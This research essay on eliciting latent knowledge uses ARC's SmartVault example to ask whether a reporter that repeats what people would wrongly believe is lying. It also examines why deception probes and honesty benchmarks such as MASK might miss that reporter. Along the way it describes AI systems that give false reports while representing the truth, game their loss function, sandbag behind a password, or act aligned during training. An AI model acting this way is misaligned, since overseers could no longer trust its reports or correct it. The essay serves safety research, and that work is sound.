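# Whether reporting predicted human answers counts as lying, and why deception detectors may miss it

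## A reporter that answers with what people would believe

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what its internal model of the world represents, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The problem is difficult because developers reward answers that people judge to be correct. A system can get that reward equally well by reporting what its world model implies or by predicting what a person would say. The two methods give the same answers when people see the situation clearly, but when people are mistaken, a system that uses the second method repeats their mistake.

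Such an answer is hard to classify. It is false, and the system may well represent the truth, but no part of the system has to be trying to mislead anyone. Definitions of lying and deception differ, so whether the answer counts as either depends on the definition. A deception detector built from examples of deliberate falsehood may or may not react to one that comes from accurately predicting human opinion.

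### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful machine-learning systems in line with human intentions. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI system does.

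The core of that system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose forecast footage would rate well. Many action sequences are too complex for a person to follow, so the person can judge them only by the footage.

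This can go wrong because a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or rigs the camera to show an intact room, produces footage just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues wanted a better solution, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because people would have to keep adding equipment to guard the diamond against their own security system.

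The predictor's internal state, however, has to reflect the tampering. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond. The forecast is right only because the predictor's calculation took account of what the robber did to the camera. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering, and they put the word in quotation marks. Whether this counts as knowledge or belief depends on one's account of machine belief, so this report uses "represents" for now.

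They propose that developers add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which answers questions in human language. The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on. Somebody can then ask the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

### Two ways to compute the reply

To compare possible reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables ("the diamond is in the room", "the voltage on this wire") and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They concede that a real neural network would be far messier, but argue that a training method meant to work in the worst case must at least work in this simple case, since a predictor might reason this way some of the time.

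The predictor first fixes the nodes it has evidence for: the first part of the video, *v*₁, and the action sequence, *a*. It then computes the joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, *z*, and uses this distribution to predict the second part of the video, *v*₂.

A direct translator starts from *z* and, for each concept in the human's net, applies a function that computes the concept from the predictor's variables. The human might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what occupies it. The function searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to the category that matches its position. The reporter then answers from the human nodes the question concerns.

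A human simulator takes only *v*₁, *a* and the forecast of *v*₂ from the predictor. It makes the inference a person would make after seeing that footage and list of actions, fills in the human's nodes with the result, and answers from those nodes.

If *q* is the question, *f* the translation from the predictor's variables into human ones, P_H the probabilities a person would arrive at, and *A* the final step that reads off an answer, the two are:

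- direct translator: reply = *A*(*q*, *f*(*z*))
- human simulator: reply = *A*(*q*, P_H(human nodes | *v*₁, *a*, forecast of *v*₂))

The second formula depends on the inferred state *z* only through the forecast footage. Anything in *z* that doesn't show on camera, and that a person couldn't work out from the actions, therefore has no effect on the answer. In the tampered vault, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's answer is that it is there.

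### Why correct training answers fit both

Developers cannot train the reporter on cases of undetectable tampering, because they have no reliable labels for them, but they can train it on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault and having people label the results. The AI's attempts at tampering would be so clumsy that anyone watching could see what happened, so what a person would conclude from the footage would match what occurred on every item in the dataset. Both reporters would answer correctly every time and get the same loss, the measure of error that gradient descent reduces by adjusting the network. Training on these labels therefore would not favor either reporter.

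*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) formalizes the training situation with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs like Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and rewards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer honest when it names the value that is most probable according to the system's own model, given what the system observes. But the system scores 1 when its answer names the value that the *evaluator* finds most probable, given what the evaluator observes, and 0 otherwise. They call a policy of always giving the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. It is ARC's human simulator, extended to evaluators that are not people.

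One example is a model that judges whether code is correct, trained on a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training set is right, the model could learn either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference shows only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, then any training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator. If the evaluator errs during training in a pattern that the system can learn, then every system that maximizes the reward is the simulator.

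How worrying this is depends on how far real training is from indifferent. Neural networks tend to settle on some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and if that tendency favoured translation strongly enough, the possibility described by the first theorem would rarely occur. The second theorem assumes a system that is optimal under every shift in its environment, which no actual system is. The proofs do show that good labels alone are not enough to ensure translation, and that the outcome also depends on which function is easier for a network to learn.

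Earlier in 2021, Christiano had argued in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the easier function might be the wrong one, for two reasons. First, the simulator may be simpler to specify. A world model that already predicts people contains most of the machinery, so the reporter need only point to the part that forecasts what a labeller would write, whereas a translator needs new machinery to put the model's contents into natural language. His illustrative figures are 1,000 bits for the part that predicts human answers and 10,000 bits for the part that translates, on top of a shared world model of a trillion bits. If each extra bit halves the weight that training gives to a function, as in the simplest formal treatments, a gap of 9,000 bits overwhelmingly favours the simulator. Second, labellers make mistakes. The simulator reproduces them and so fits the data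 better, while the translator is penalised slightly whenever it gives a right answer that a labeller marked wrong.

The bit counts are not measurements, and ARC's own report also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. A simulator has to specify a person's whole model of the world and how the person reasons with it. A translator has to specify only how each human concept maps onto the predictor's variables, and it can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. By this argument, the translator is simpler. But the simulator's complexity stays about the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's can increase with every layer that separates the predictor's concepts from human ones. Christiano and colleagues give the example of answering how many people are in a room using a predictor that works with atoms or fields. Which is simpler therefore depends on whether the system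 had to model people anyway and on how far its concepts are from human ones.

Further evidence on labellers' mistakes is mixed. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used small, error-prone language models to stand in for unreliable human demonstrators. The models that learned from them copied the errors and performed far worse than they could after training on correct answers. However, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point to experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and avoids some of its errors. Their explanation is that scattered errors are hard to fit, while a short rule can capture a systematic error, such as a habit of rewarding agreement, and greatly reduce the loss. This fits the second theorem's condition, which concerns errors that can be learned.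 It also suggests that occasional carelessness among labellers matters less than a shared blind spot.

To get better labels, ARC considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. The operator knows which software vulnerability the plan exploited, even if an observer might never think to check for it. A reporter that imitates the observer gets such items wrong. A reporter that does the best possible inference with human concepts still gets them right, because it checks for every vulnerability a human could have thought of. It fails only when the vault's AI uses some fact about transistors that no human understands. Better labels therefore reduce the number of disagreement cases, the questions on which the predicted human answer differs from what the system's own world model implies, but the remaining cases are the ones people are least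 able to notice.

### One disagreement case, with numbers

The following figures are invented. Before watching anything, a person gives the diamond a 0.75 chance of surviving the night. The person also assumes that the camera is certain to show the diamond if it is there, and that if it is gone there is a one-in-eight chance that something would still make the camera show one. The footage shows a diamond. By Bayes' rule the person should now put the probability that it is present at

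0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125) = 0.96.

The predictor has processed the same night. Its state includes the action sequence's effect on the camera's memory, which no human watching would recognise, and assigns a probability of 0.03 to the diamond being present. When someone asks the reporter, "Is the diamond still there?", it answers "Yes."

Given what the person can see, 0.96 is the right number, and the reporter has forecast it accurately. But its one-word reply flatly contradicts the predictor's state.

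A "Yes" looks the same from the outside whatever produced it. Three questions about the system's internals separate the cases that matter for definitions and for detectors. Does the system represent the true answer? Does the true answer influence the reply other than through the footage? Does the reply depend on the effect it will have on the listener? The table's names for the three simulators are not standard.

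| System | Represents the true answer? | True answer influences the reply? | Expected effect on the listener influences the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Informed simulator | Yes | No | No |
| Uninformed simulator | No, only facts that imply it | No | No |
| Strategic simulator | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |

The case above, where the predictor's state contains the 0.03, fits an informed simulator. The system has computed that the diamond is almost certainly gone, but the reporter does not use the result. If an experimenter changed the 0.03 to 0.97 and left the forecast footage unchanged, a direct translator would switch its answer from "No" to "Yes", while an informed simulator would answer "Yes" both times.

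An uninformed simulator gives the same reply but has no 0.03 to ignore. Christiano and colleagues describe a situation that produces one, while discussing whether developers could penalise reporters for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. A skilled robber rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. When the predictor has computed only as far as the rigging, it has enough to determine what the human will believe, but it has not yet computed whether the theft takes place. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop there and say that the diamond is safe. The system contains or could derive every fact needed for the true answer, but it has not yet derived that answer.

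Whether a predictor is informed is a matter of degree. A predictor that tracks atoms at every point in space has no node for "the diamond is present", but a short loop over the points would compute it, so it is unclear whether the predictor represents the answer or only implies it. ARC therefore keeps to clear cases. It counts a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. ARC thinks the model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not occur. The informed simulator in the vault easily meets this standard, but many real cases of disagreement would not.

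A strategic simulator says "Yes" because of the effects it predicts that answer will have. The answer might earn a high rating, or reassure the owner, who then leaves the system running. Christiano calls the general policy of trying to "game the loss function" the instrumental policy. A system that follows it answers questions well only as long as good answers lower the loss. He notes that this is closely related to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, but he often means a narrower case, in which the model games the loss as an end in itself rather than to gain influence.

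The informed and strategic simulators both make a forecast about a person, but the informed simulator forecasts what the person would conclude *from the footage*, while the strategic simulator forecasts what the person will do or believe *after hearing the reply*. Suppose the owner announces that an inspector will open the vault tomorrow and that the system will lose reward for any reply that turns out false. The announcement gives a strategic simulator that represents the truth a reason to say "No". It doesn't affect an informed simulator, because it doesn't change what a person would infer from last night's video. The truth therefore influences a strategic reply only "sometimes", when the system consults it to judge whether a false answer would be discovered.

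A reporter's reply can depend on the predictor's state without depending on the true answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposals from outsiders, includes a counterexample in which the reporter treats the predictor's state as a random seed. Several possible worlds fit the footage, and the reporter uses the seed to pick one and describe it. Disturbing the predictor's state may well change the reply, but the change has nothing to do with where the diamond is. The table's column on influence therefore covers whether the true answer itself affects the reply.

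### How a detector reads a network

All of these systems answer "Yes", so a detector can't tell them apart by that reply. Many detectors use activations instead. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Activations contain the information the model has computed so far, in a form that people cannot read directly.

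A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. The usual linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an example lies. Deception probes are trained on responses labelled honest or deceptive, and truth probes on statements labelled true or false.

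Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe how to build a truth probe. For each claim, they write two prompts that ask whether it is true and differ only in ending with "Yes" or "No". They record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer, then subtract the "Yes" average from the "Yes" activations and the "No" average from the "No" activations. This removes most of the difference caused by the words themselves. The truth score is the remaining difference between the pair, measured along the probe's direction. The procedure doesn't guarantee that this direction corresponds to truth. They found that when a dataset contains a more prominent feature, such as the political leaning of a statement, most of the methods they tried picked out that feature even when the prompt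 asked about factual correctness.

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a cut-off called the detection threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Even a rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 false alarms over a million honest answers.

Since the threshold is a choice, researchers often report a figure that does not depend on it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose, in another invented example, that a deception probe scores three deceptive responses at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive response scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible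 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With the threshold at 0.5, the same probe catches two of the three deceptive responses and wrongly flags one of the four honest ones.

The probe's AUROC of 0.92 measures how well it separates the particular deceptive and honest responses it was tested on, and that figure would not necessarily hold for a new kind of false answer.

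### From thought experiment to trained models

ARC originally constructed the human simulator as a thought experiment, a counterexample in which training could produce a bad reporter. It did not claim that any existing system was a human simulator, but it did remark that as language models approach and surpass human abilities, it may become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

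I found no work from 2025 or 2026 that claims to have identified a full human simulator in a trained model, though such work may exist. The closest claim comes from Harris and colleagues, who restate the contrast between translator and simulator and write that the gap is "empirical rather than purely theoretical". They cite findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that classifiers trained on hidden activations can distinguish true claims from false ones even when the model's text is misleading. These findings show that a network can represent the truth while its output departs from it, but not that the output came from a forecast of human judgement, as a simulator's would.

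Harris and colleagues' own experiments concern political slant and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In the sycophancy experiment, a model with seven billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and its reward depended partly on agreeing with the user. When each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompt described a strict evaluator, the model approved 21.6 per cent of false answers, against 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. The results varied a good deal, and three of the nine training runs showed no real benefit. The replies did come to depend on a description of who was judging, but the user's mistaken answer was printed in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it and did not have to infer what someone would believe from evidence.

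*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides evidence for part of this mechanism. It trained a probe on models playing characters from past eras, to separate falsehoods that people of the era believed from falsehoods they did not. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. So a network can represent "people like this would accept it" separately from "it is true", which any informed simulator would need to do. However, these models were role-playing on instruction, whereas the reporter would have learned to answer this way in training. The paper also cautions that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

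A gap between what a model has taken in and what it asserts has also appeared after ordinary training on human feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the information it had just seen, using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after, with a 95 per cent confidence interval on the drop of 0.278 to 0.334. The model's internal beliefs, as estimated from multiple-choice questions, did not degrade to the same extent. This resembles an informed simulator in that the truth is available to the model but has much less influence on its reply. But a model that has learned to please users is not necessarily predicting what they would conclude for themselves.

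The closest example among trained reporters comes from research on tools that describe a network's activations in words. One language model, the verbaliser, receives another model's activations and has to describe what they represent, which is very nearly the reporter's task. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the descriptions often reflect the verbaliser's existing knowledge rather than the contents of the other model's activations. In those cases, the verbaliser gave plausible answers without translating the activations, but it used its own knowledge rather than a simulated person's.

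Experiments can also show that models know more than human labels bring out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task on which human annotators were about 60 per cent accurate. A method that used no human labels got 80 per cent accuracy from a pretrained model, matching training on correct labels, while prompting the same model with the annotators' labels got less. A human simulator would produce this pattern, but so would noise in the labels. The annotators' labels on the 48 examples used for prompting were only 53.8 per cent accurate, close to chance, and a model can learn little from such examples whether or not it is simulating anyone. A forum post, *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, builds on a similar gap. Careful elicitation recovers the sex of a blog's author about 80 per cent of the time when the model compares pairs. The experimenters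 trained only on stretches of the model's reasoning that do not mention the author's sex, so the training data omitted the truth without putting a false human answer in its place.

To show that a trained model is an informed simulator, a researcher would have to demonstrate that it represents the true answer, that its reply matches what people would wrongly say, and that a computation about people produces the reply. Each of the studies above provides at most part of this evidence. The last requirement is the hardest to meet because current methods do not cleanly separate what a model represents as true from what it represents a person as believing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites distinguishing a model's actual knowledge from that of a simulated entity as an example of an unsolved problem. Friedl and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, ask for experiments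 on models built with hidden knowledge, so that researchers know in advance what an honest report would contain.

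## Whether the answer is a lie: definitions based on belief

Even if researchers showed that a trained system is an informed simulator, and agreed on what its predictor represents and how its reporter arrived at "Yes", they could still disagree about whether the reply was a lie. Most definitions of lying require the speaker to believe that the statement is false, but they differ on what else a lie requires. It is also not obvious what counts as belief in a machine whose world model and answers come from different parts.

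### The traditional definition

Under the definition philosophers most widely accept, lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), divides this into four conditions, at least two of which are hard to apply to the vault's reporter.

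Lying requires a statement. A nod can be a statement because convention gives it a meaning, which a faked limp lacks. "Yes" on a screen seems to qualify too. But on a common account from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, making a statement requires intending the hearer to realise that the words carry one of their standard senses. On this account, a system with no intentions could not make a statement, so it could never lie, whatever it represented.

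The speaker must also believe that the statement is false, but it need not actually be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied. Similarly, if the diamond had survived the night despite the predictor's estimate of 0.03, the informed simulator's "Yes" would be true but would still meet this condition, provided that the estimate counts as a belief.

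Lying requires an addressee whom the speaker takes to be a person able to understand. A human simulator models a person's reasoning, but its mechanism does not require it to represent that person as the one who asked.

The last condition is that the speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement. Neither the informed nor the uninformed simulator meets it, because the reply's effect on the listener plays no part in producing the reply. A strategic simulator meets it if it says "Yes" so that the owner will believe the answer, or if it tries to get a high rating by convincing the owner. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, instead require the speaker to intend that the listener think the speaker believes the statement. The informed and uninformed simulators don't meet that condition either.

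### Lies without an intent to deceive

Many philosophers now think that someone can lie without intending to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he did not. The student assumes the dean knows he is guilty, but the dean punishes only students who confess. The student isn't trying to convince anyone, yet he seems to be lying. Philosophers call such statements bald-faced lies.

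To include them, Carson replaces the intention with a warrant, an implicit guarantee that what one says is true. On his first definition, a person lies by making a false statement that they believe to be false or probably false, or simply do not believe, in a context where they thereby guarantee its truth to the listener. A speaker who thinks they are giving no such guarantee is not lying. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". Don Fallis at first required liars to believe that they are in a conversation where the norm against saying false things applies. After counterexamples, he instead required them to intend to communicate something false.

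These proposals treat the informed simulator differently. On Carson's first definition, the context supplies the guarantee of truth. When a vault's owner asks its security system whether the diamond is there, the answer carries that guarantee if any machine's answer does, and the simulator holds no contrary view. Fallis requires a belief about the conversation in one version of his definition and an intention in the other. Jennifer Saul, who otherwise follows Carson, requires speakers to believe they are in a setting that warrants truth. No step of the simulator's forecast has to represent the conversation, so a definition can drop the intent to deceive and still require a state of mind that the simulator lacks.

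The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection to Carson's definition, which is that a guarantee invites the listener to rely on what one says, and the student can hardly be inviting a dean who already knows the truth to do that. The objection doesn't apply to the vault case. The owner there does not know the truth and will rely on the simulator's answer, so the simulator fits Carson's definition better than the cases he designed it for.

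However, bald-faced lies give only limited support for calling the simulator a liar. The student knows what he did and chooses his words with that in mind. His case suggests that a liar need not try to make the listener believe something false, but not that a reply can be a lie when the speaker's knowledge had no influence on it. Fallis also notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that someone could accept that bald-faced lies are lies and still suggest that the standard definition captures the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

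### Definitions written for language models

Researchers who build lie detectors need a definition they can apply to thousands of transcripts, and most of them leave intent out. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false. According to its Appendix F, a model that names Toronto as the capital of France because a user told it to answer incorrectly has lied, even though it probably did not expect the user to believe it. A model also lies if it generally knows the right answer but gives another because it is temporarily confused, even if it does not represent the answer as false at that moment. A model that named Toronto consistently across diverse contexts would be making a genuine error rather than lying.

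Wang and colleagues want their definition to cover exactly those false statements that somebody could in principle detect with access to the model and no outside knowledge. People who oversee a system that knows more than they do may have no independent way to check its answers, so their best remaining hope may be to compare what it says with what it believes. This reasoning supports calling an informed simulator's false answer a lie, since its own world model contains the correct answer. But the definition also excludes genuine errors, and a thorough simulator says that the diamond is safe every time anyone asks, in any wording, which is roughly how Wang and colleagues describe a sincere mistake. Whether the answer counts as a lie depends on whether consistent behaviour means only what the system says or also what it forecasts and does.

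One of Wang and colleagues' test models is a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 trained to solve mathematics problems as the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 would, unless the prompt contains a password, in which case it imitates the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. Without the password it reproduces a less able solver's mistakes, much as a human simulator reproduces the mistakes of a less informed observer. Wang and colleagues concede that these answers are less clearly lies than the others in their study. The model might believe them, its beliefs might vary so much with context that none of them is its real belief, or it might not realise that the answers are false.

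They count the answers as lies anyway, partly because the model can often find the faults afterwards. When they had the model write the user's next message, it acknowledged an error after 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, but also after 40 per cent of the correct ones, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. They also have a condition under which the model answers correctly, which is when it is given the password, and the vault's owner has no such condition.

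*Liars' Bench*, a dataset of honest and lying transcripts that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't require intent either. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), the dataset defines lying as a model's stating something it believes to be false, and it targets lying partly to avoid having to establish deceptive intent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses the dataset, counts a reply as a lie if the prompt instructed the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The label therefore doesn't depend on whether the model formed any intention of its own.

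Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, follow Mahon and define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent of causing the receiver to believe it. Their definition requires intent, but their test does not measure it. They write scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, such as the readers of a press statement, and say that they build the intent into these examples. The score compares the model's belief with its answer when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. To find out what the model believes, they ask neutral questions, three times directly and, if the answer is yes or no, two more times indirectly. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

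An informed simulator would pass this test. It answers "Yes" both to the neutral questions and under pressure, as long as the pressure doesn't change what a person would conclude from the footage. MASK would record it as an honest model with an inaccurate belief. The *Liars' Bench* labels would miss it too, because it doesn't give the right answer in any condition. Both methods infer a model's beliefs from its answers, and the simulator's answers never draw on the world model that contains the truth.

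*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), uses a narrower definition. It also leaves out intent, but it requires the model to know, in the context where it makes the statement, that the statement is false. According to the paper, the definitions used by Anthropic and *Liars' Bench* allow the contrary belief to be held in any context. Cooney and colleagues chose the stricter rule so that detectors can target the signal associated with lying. Under this definition, a model does not lie if it has learned a false reply as a conditioned reflex and has no internal sense of asserting something false.

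The informed simulator meets only half of that requirement. When it replies, the system represents that the diamond is gone. But it need not represent that *its reply* is false, because nothing in the mechanism compares the reply with the predictor's state.

### Whether the system believes that the diamond is gone

On one account, a belief is something inside the system. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, and for evidence that the model uses the tag to work out what to output. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees. Roughly, it should be mostly right (accuracy), respect the logical relations between sentences (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use).

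Some critics hold that a system trained only to predict text cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and in the process they came to track the truth in some domains. The vault's predictor would be similar, since it represents the diamond's location in order to do its task of forecasting footage.

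The use requirement is the difficult one for the informed simulator. The 0.03 doesn't affect the reply, and it may not affect the forecast either, since the rigged camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The diamond's location would matter for other footage, such as what a newly installed camera would show the next morning. If "use" means that the system generally relies on representations of this kind, then the system believes that the diamond is gone. If "use" means that the 0.03 must help produce this particular output, then the system has no such belief and its "Yes" is not a lie. The first reading is more plausible, because people also believe many things that don't affect what they are currently saying.

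The uninformed simulator has no tag for the diamond's absence, so on this account it does not believe its reply is false. It doesn't believe the reply is true either, which satisfies the belief condition in Carson's weaker wording and in Sorensen's definition. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, a claim they are agnostic about. For machines, however, the weaker wording is too broad. A program that looked up stored answers in a table would believe nothing, so everything it printed would satisfy the condition.

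Smith and colleagues prefer an account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. An explicit internal representation may be sufficient, but it is not necessary.

But inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour also requires knowing what it wants. If the vault's system wants to tell the truth, its replies indicate that it believes the diamond is there. If it wants to say what people would say, it could give the same replies while believing that the diamond is gone. Smith and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with language models. Nobody is sure which goals to attribute to them, and nearly all their behaviour in conversation is talk, so there is little other behaviour to compare with what they say.

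One way to find out what a person believes is to offer them a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment rule based on the Brier score, under which someone who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it does not. A person who wants money does best by announcing their real probability. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. The vault adds another obstacle, because somebody has to settle the bet. If a person settles it from the footage, they will conclude that the diamond is there. The bet then rewards the simulator, since announcing 0.96 earns $0.9984 and announcing 0.03 earns $0.0591.

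A system's behavior outside of answering the question can settle which belief to attribute to it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. One such model said it had no information when asked directly, but used feminine forms when asked to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. Similarly, the vault's predictor would forecast that a new camera installed tomorrow will show an empty pedestal. The best way to predict everything the system does would be to treat it as believing that the diamond is gone and following a separate policy for answering questions.

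By this standard the uninformed simulator may hold the same belief, since it would predict the same empty pedestal if its computation went far enough. A critic could reply that a system doesn't believe a conclusion it hasn't yet reached. Wang and colleagues seem to disagree, since their definition counts mistakes as dishonest if the model can recognise them. But their confused model already has the right answer in other contexts, whereas the uninformed simulator has never had it.

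### Whose belief counts

So far we have treated the system as a single speaker, but in ARC's design the predictor and the reporter are separate parts. The reporter's only estimate of where the diamond is comes from the 0.96 it computed for a human observer. If we consider the reporter alone and judge it by its behaviour, it believes that the diamond is there. It is then sincere but misinformed, so it is not lying under a definition that requires the speaker to believe that its statement is false.

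Two considerations favour looking at the whole system. First, Anthropic's definition refers to the model that generated the statement, and a single language model may have no clear boundary between a part that stores knowledge and a part that produces statements. Second, the reporter has access to the predictor's computation, though it doesn't use most of it.

But if we treat the whole as one speaker, we may have to call a statement a lie even when the part that produced it had no access to the truth. Suppose a company's engineers have recorded that a product leaks, and its press office, which has never seen the records, announces that it does not. Many people would hesitate to say that the company lied unless someone who knew about the leak had shaped the announcement.

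The same hesitation is reasonable here, because Anthropic's definition requires that the model make a statement and believe it to be false, but doesn't require any connection between the two. Definitions of lying in people can usually leave that connection unstated, since what people believe normally affects what they say. The informed simulator can meet both conditions without it. Whether someone calls its reply a lie then depends on whether they think a mismatch between statement and belief is enough, or that a liar must speak *in spite of* the belief.

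### Whether the reporter claims anything about the diamond

A defender of the reporter could also say that it correctly answered a different question, "What would a person say?" On this view, the reporter has said nothing the system believes to be false.

Wang and colleagues accept that their definition does not clearly classify statements whose meaning is unclear. "Harry Potter is a teenage wizard" is false of the real world but true of the novels, and the vault's "Yes" might similarly be true of the observer's picture of the room. But with Harry Potter, speaker and listener both know the statement is about the novels. Polite untruths also rely on a shared understanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", meaning only that she would find it inconvenient to see him. On the traditional definition the servant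 is not lying, provided he believes the visitor understands the phrase that way. The vault's owner has no such understanding, because she asked about the diamond and takes the answer to be about the diamond.

The defender's interpretation also makes the reporter's answer correct however the owner words her question. Suppose she says, "Never mind what anyone would think. Is it really there?" The reporter predicts how a person would answer that and again says "Yes". The defender must then claim that it answered the question of what a person would think, which she had set aside. That interpretation describes how the reporter produces its words, but doesn't settle what they mean.

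A more modest defence is that the reporter may have honestly misunderstood the question. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears might lead it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. A reporter trained on human labels could likewise have come to treat the labeller's answer as the right one, though the owner would be no better informed.

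The reporter's answer may be an assertion even if it does not express the system's own belief. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist schoolteacher who tells her pupils that humans evolved from an earlier species because she knows the scientific evidence supports it, although she does not believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. If the teacher's statement is an assertion, a speaker can assert something without expressing their own belief.

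The teacher sets aside a personal conviction in favour of the best evidence she has. The reporter lacks this excuse because, although the footage supports its answer, the system holds better evidence. The teacher's case also raises a problem for the belief clause. If she believes that evolution is false and wants her pupils to accept it, the traditional definition makes her a liar. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that saying something one believes is false, with the intention that others believe it, is enough for a lie.

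The reporter could also be compared to a spokesperson. A press secretary asserts things on an employer's behalf, which philosophers call proxy assertion, and the employer's position is what mainly matters. It is unclear whom the reporter would be speaking for. An ordinary observer has given it no authority, and the owner doesn't know that it is relaying an observer's view. The developer is a better candidate, but then the belief clause would apply to the developer, who sincerely thinks the diamond is there, so nobody would have lied.

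Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, intentions or the capacity to make assertions. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that to assert something a speaker must be open to sanctions from those it talks to, and that current language models are not. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne place what chatbots say in an intermediate category, proto-assertion. If the sceptics are right, no language model lies in the philosophers' sense, even when its falsehoods are deliberate, so their objection applies to all language models, not only the simulator.

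Defining lying only by its effect on users would avoid the dispute. Williams and colleagues point out that this definition does not suit research on detecting lies from a model's internals, which is based on the assumption that the internal states matter.

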